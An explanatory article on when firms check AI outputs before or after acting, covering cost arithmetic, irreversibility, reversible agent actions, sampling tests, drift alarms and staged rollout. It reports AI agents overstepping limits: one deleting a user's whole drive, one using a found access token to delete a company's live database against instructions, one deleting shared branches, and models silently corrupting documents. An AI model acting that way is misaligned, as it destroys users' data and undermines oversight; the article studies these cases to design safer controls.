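As in the basic cost rule, p is the chance of an error, L is its cost, c is the cost of a check and d is the catch rate. In addition, w is the cost of making one case wait for its check, and u is the share of the loss that a late check can still undo.

1. Checking first costs c + w, plus p(1 − d)L for the errors that reviewers miss.
2. Acting first and checking later costs c + p(1 − d)L, plus pdL(1 − u) for the damage that errors do before reviewers catch them.
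3. The check and the missed errors cost the same either way, so acting first is cheaper when w > pdL(1 − u).

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors and a late check can undo 75% of the loss, perhaps because a clerk can move a misdirected complaint to the right department that afternoon. The table gives the average cost per message.

| Band | Never check | Act first, check later | Check first | Acting first beats checking first if waiting costs more than |
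|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.40 | $2.16 | $2.08 + w | $0.08 |
| B | $2.40 | $2.96 | $2.48 + w | $0.48 |
| C | $9.00 | $5.60 | $3.80 + w | $1.80 |

Waiting for the check adds the cost w to every message, while acting early does damage only when the label is wrong. Even a small w can therefore justify acting first on labels that are usually right. In bands A and B, however, checking only a sample of messages after acting is cheaper still, and it is enough to show whether the error rate has changed.

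If the firm can't undo anything, the figure for band C rises to $7.20, and a late check recovers nothing. The firm then has to choose between checking first and never checking, and never checking is cheaper if waiting costs more than $5.20.

The share of the loss that a check can undo also shrinks with time. If the customer with the misdirected complaint has left by Friday, a check on Friday recovers nothing. In band C, a late check is worth doing only while it can undo at least 28% of the loss (2/7.20).

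### The economics of irreversible choices

Economists studied the same problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. Because a government can postpone building but can't undo it, it has a reason to wait if it expects to learn more about what the area is worth, even when building looks slightly better on today's evidence. Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in 1974. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

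Suppose a model classifies a message as a request to close an account and delete its history, and it is right with probability 0.8. Closing the account is worth $10 to the firm if the customer wanted it and costs $30 if not. Closing it now is worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $30 = $2 on average, which is better than doing nothing. But the firm could instead ask the customer tomorrow and close the account only if the answer is yes, which is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 on average. The firm should therefore wait unless a day's delay costs more than $6. This holds even if the firm is indifferent to risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

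If the firm could reopen the account with its history intact, closing it today and asking tomorrow would also be worth $8, so the firm would gain nothing by waiting. As in Good's theorem, information has value only if the person who receives it can still choose differently.

Sometimes waiting to check does harm that can't be undone. If a customer reports that a thief is using their card, money leaves the account while the message waits in a queue. Blocking the card at once is the cautious choice, because the firm can unblock it in a minute if the AI mislabeled the message. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to choose the option that can be undone, which sometimes means acting before checking.

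### What it takes to undo an action

In classical planning, a branch of AI research, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the starting state. *POLAR* (2026) starts from this definition and describes a system for screening the actions of AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions such as editing files or sending messages.

A reverse action alone doesn't ensure that a change can be undone in practice. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that software tools declare how reversible their actions are. The declaration can include the reverse action, who has the authority to restore the earlier state, the cost of compensating for the action, and how long the old data remain available. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but those marks include none of these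 details.

The firm could make a similar list for its own actions.

| Action | What would undo it | How long that works |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message to billing | Sending it to another department | Until someone in billing acts on it |
| Delete a customer's record | Restoring a saved copy | Until the firm deletes the copy |
| Pay a refund | Asking the customer to return it | The customer may refuse at any time |
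| Email one customer's address to another | Nothing | – |

Reclaiming a refund is an example of compensation, which offsets an action without reversing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail. The paper also warns that software resuming from a saved state may repeat payments and emails unless it has a record of what it already sent.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make fewer actions irreversible. The system lets an agent make reversible changes on a separate copy of the data and holds anything meant for the outside world in an outbox until the system has validated it. The firm could then let an agent draft 200 replies and update the matching records overnight, and check the batch in the morning. Only the sending has to wait, which delays the work less than stopping for approval 200 times would.

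### Errors that build on one another

A late check may find an error only after other work depends on it. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%. If every step after the first error is wasted, a firm that checks only at the end throws away an average of 3.4 steps, not counting the first wrong step. If it checks after every five steps and corrects what it finds, the waste falls to about 0.8 steps.

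Real errors may not be independent, and an agent may notice and correct an early mistake, so 67% isn't a forecast for any particular system. But long jobs go wrong much more often than single answers. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev judged 96.5% of film reviews correctly in one large collection, but finished only 42% of 90 text adventure games and 21% of the missions in another game. These games also require memory and planning, so accumulated errors explain only part of the difference.

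Documents can deteriorate in the same way. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on simulated long editing jobs in 52 fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, leading models in April 2026, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. A steady loss of 1.4% per interaction would produce the same total, but the actual errors were rare and severe. The models gave no sign of them, so someone who checked the document after three interactions might have found nothing wrong. An editor who kept every version could go back to the last good one, but would have to merge in any sound later work by hand.

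Many errors can also happen at once. The 75% in the table depends on clerks having time to correct them. Band C normally produces 1,350 wrong labels a day. If a faulty update sent all 3,000 messages to the wrong department, the clerks would fall behind, and the firm would lose many customers before anyone reached their complaints. A limit on volume caps the damage done before the first check. If the firm allows 200 automatic refunds a day, averaging $40, and checks them every evening, it can't pay out more than about $8,000 by mistake before the check.

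### Agents that deleted data

In November 2025, a photographer in Greece asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to help him write a program that would sort his pictures by rating. He had switched on a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), the agent tried to clear the project's temporary files but ran the command on his whole D: drive. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and he couldn't recover the files, though most of them were also on another drive. The report is based on his account and screen recordings, and Google said it was investigating.

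By checking afterwards, he could only have learned what he had lost. His second copy helped him more than any check, because he could use it to restore most of what he had deleted.

A deletion in April 2026 seemed worse at first. A coding agent working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the company's live database from the servers of Railway, a hosting company. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

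That entry also lists the backups as deleted, but Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that people who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too, and Abdelwahab advises readers to "make the destructive thing slow". The token also gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the task needed.

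A delay like this helps only if someone checks before it ends. If a firm reviews its agents' deletions every Friday, a 48-hour window will already have closed on anything the agents deleted before Wednesday.

### How often users approve without looking

Many agents ask for permission before they act, and users nearly always agree. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%.

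Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. Anthropic therefore paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. Each saw one dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences, and the result favours a feature that Anthropic was introducing. Even so, a firm shouldn't count a click on "approve" as a check with an 80% catch rate.

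Users are more critical when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Someone may reject a plan only to improve it, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the rates fit the idea that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic examined were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user once in 125 actions. Claude Code's automatic mode partly follows this principle. It allows edits inside the project folder without a check, because version control keeps the earlier text and people can review the changes later. Other actions go to a classifier meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent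 to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

Irreversible actions are a small share of the total, but if they were spread evenly, a session of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

### Code produced faster than people can review it

Checks made after the action still need reviewers, and AI can produce work faster than a firm can add them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

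| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. For every 100 changes made before the rise, 310 were made afterwards, and the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on around three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

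This doesn't seem to have hurt the company so far. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. The reversal rate doesn't measure security holes, service failures, or code that has become hard to maintain. The company also had a generous budget for AI tools and many new code repositories, so results may differ at other firms.

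Programmers disagree about how much human review code needs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code. Supporters of this approach see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains. Others want people to be involved in every step and accountable for it. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that nobody reads any more. This is more useful than requiring people to review everything if they will only click "approve".

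The same arithmetic applies to the firm's messages. If 3,000 messages a day need a late check and the staff can manage 2,500, the queue grows by 500 a day. After 20 working days it contains 10,000 messages, and a new one waits four days for its check. By then the reviewers may be able to undo very little. Checking the oldest messages first can make every check come too late, even though that order seems fair. If the firm instead ranks messages by the loss a check can still prevent, it can drop those for which a check would cost more than it saves.

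### Sampling answers after the firm has acted on them

The firm can still detect a rise in errors among labels it accepts without individual checks by reviewing a random sample of them. The sample has to include the most confident answers, because reviewers who see only the messages below the threshold will never learn that errors have risen in band A.

Suppose the firm wants to show that fewer than 2% of a group of labels are wrong. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors among n random labels would be 0.98<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% at n = 149, so finding no errors in 149 random labels supports a rate under 2% with 95% confidence. If the firm decides beforehand to allow one error, it needs to check 236 labels.

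These numbers are right only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80%, a true rate of 2% looks like 1.6%, and the firm needs 186 clean cases instead of 149. The test also suits only groups with error rates far below the limit. Band A, with an error rate of 2%, would pass only about one time in 20, while a group with a rate of 0.2% would pass about three times in four.

The firm should choose the sample by a random draw that neither the model nor the staff can influence. It should also store the message, the model version, the confidence and the action taken. Without those records, a reviewer who finds an error can't find other messages that may have gone wrong in the same way.

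### Deciding in advance when to stop

If band A's error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the model makes 320 extra errors a day. If the firm checks a sample once a week, up to 2,240 extra errors can get through before anyone notices, at a cost of $44,800. Checking a sample daily reduces that maximum to 320 errors, or $6,400.

One workable rule is to check 100 random band A labels every day, at a cost of $200, and stop accepting the band automatically if seven or more are wrong. At the normal error rate, this would raise a false alarm on about one day in 250. If the error rate rose to 10%, the rule would have an 88% chance of raising the alarm on the first day.

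A firm that can afford only 20 checks a day has to combine several days' results, but it can't simply repeat an ordinary test every evening. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 independent tries. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. In a version based on E. S. Page's work in the 1950s, the firm keeps a running score that compares an error rate of 10% with one of 2%:

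1. Start at 1.
2. Multiply the score by 5 for each wrong label (0.10/0.02) and by 0.918 for each right one (0.90/0.98).
3. If the score drops below 1, set it back to 1, so that a long good spell can't hide a later decline.
4. Stop automatic acceptance when the score reaches 1,000.

Five wrong labels among the first 18 would be enough to trigger the alarm. If the true error rate stays at 2%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 checked labels, or 50 days. If the rate jumps to 10%, the score reaches 1,000 after about 80 labels on average, or four days. In that time about 1,280 extra errors get through, costing $25,600, so the cheaper sample loses money overall if such jumps are at all common. The score also responds slowly to smaller rises, such as one from 2% to 4%, unless the firm designs it to detect them.

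The firm should write down its rule before it sees any results, because once an alarm has gone off, a manager with a busy department will find reasons to wait for one more day's data. The rule should name the person who can switch off automatic acceptance and the evidence needed to switch it back on.

It also needs to specify what happens to the messages in the meantime. Checking all 4,000 band A messages by hand would take 200 hours a day at three minutes each, and few firms have enough spare staff for that. Returning to the previous version of the model may be more realistic. The firm also has to recheck the messages it has accepted since the last good sample, starting with those that led to actions it can still undo.

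### Drift and model updates

Error rates can rise when customers start asking about a new product, the firm reorganises its departments, or the supplier changes the model. These are all forms of drift, which makes earlier reliability measurements out of date.

Some warning signs are visible without labels. If band A usually contains 40% of messages but contains only 25% one morning, or if "refunds" becomes twice as common, something has probably changed. Checking for these signs is quick and takes little work, but only labelled samples reveal the most dangerous case, in which the model is wrong more often but just as confident.

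To help find the cause of a drop in accuracy, the firm can run the model every week on a fixed set of old messages with known labels. If accuracy falls on both the old set and the fresh sample, the model has probably changed. If it falls only on the fresh sample, the messages or the rules have probably changed. Deußer and colleagues tested a fixed version of Jev, 1.13.0, and published its stored responses, so others can send the same requests to later versions and compare the results.

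Before adopting a new version, the firm can run both versions on the same day's messages and act only on the old one's labels. It then needs to check only the messages on which the two disagree, because the others can't affect which version is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000. If the new version is right on 160 of those, the old one on 110 and neither on 30, the new version makes 50 fewer errors a day. Checking the 300 messages costs $600. The firm also has to measure calibration again, since a new version may give different confidence figures for the same labels and make the old threshold unsafe.

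Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that makes software for prison, probation and parole staff, has people continue checking a system even after it is in full use. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz introduces a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings between officers and the people they supervise.

| Phase | Review by people | Limit on meetings per week |
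|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | All outputs, within two business days | 20 |
| 2. Limited use | All outputs, alongside automated review | 50 |
| 3. Wider use | 10%, including every flagged output | 200 |
| 4. General release | A statistical sample, alongside automated review of everything | None |

A tool moves to the next phase only if its rate of serious errors is below a set limit, which gets stricter with each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase. After release, reviewers read every output the automated system flags and a sample of those it rates as good. Inagaki says this is because the underlying models can change unpredictably, so a low error rate one month may not hold the next.

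The volume limits matter most in the early phases, because these checks come after the action. A summary that wrongly records someone as admitting to drug use could affect their liberty, and a correction two days later may not undo everything that followed. A limit of 20 meetings a week exposes few people to that risk while Recidiviz learns how often the tool fails.

The limits also slow the learning. In the third phase, people review at most about 20 meetings a week if they keep to 10%, and they review some of those because the software flagged them. Even if all 20 were chosen at random, collecting 149 cases would take about seven and a half weeks. A model update in the sixth week would restart the count.
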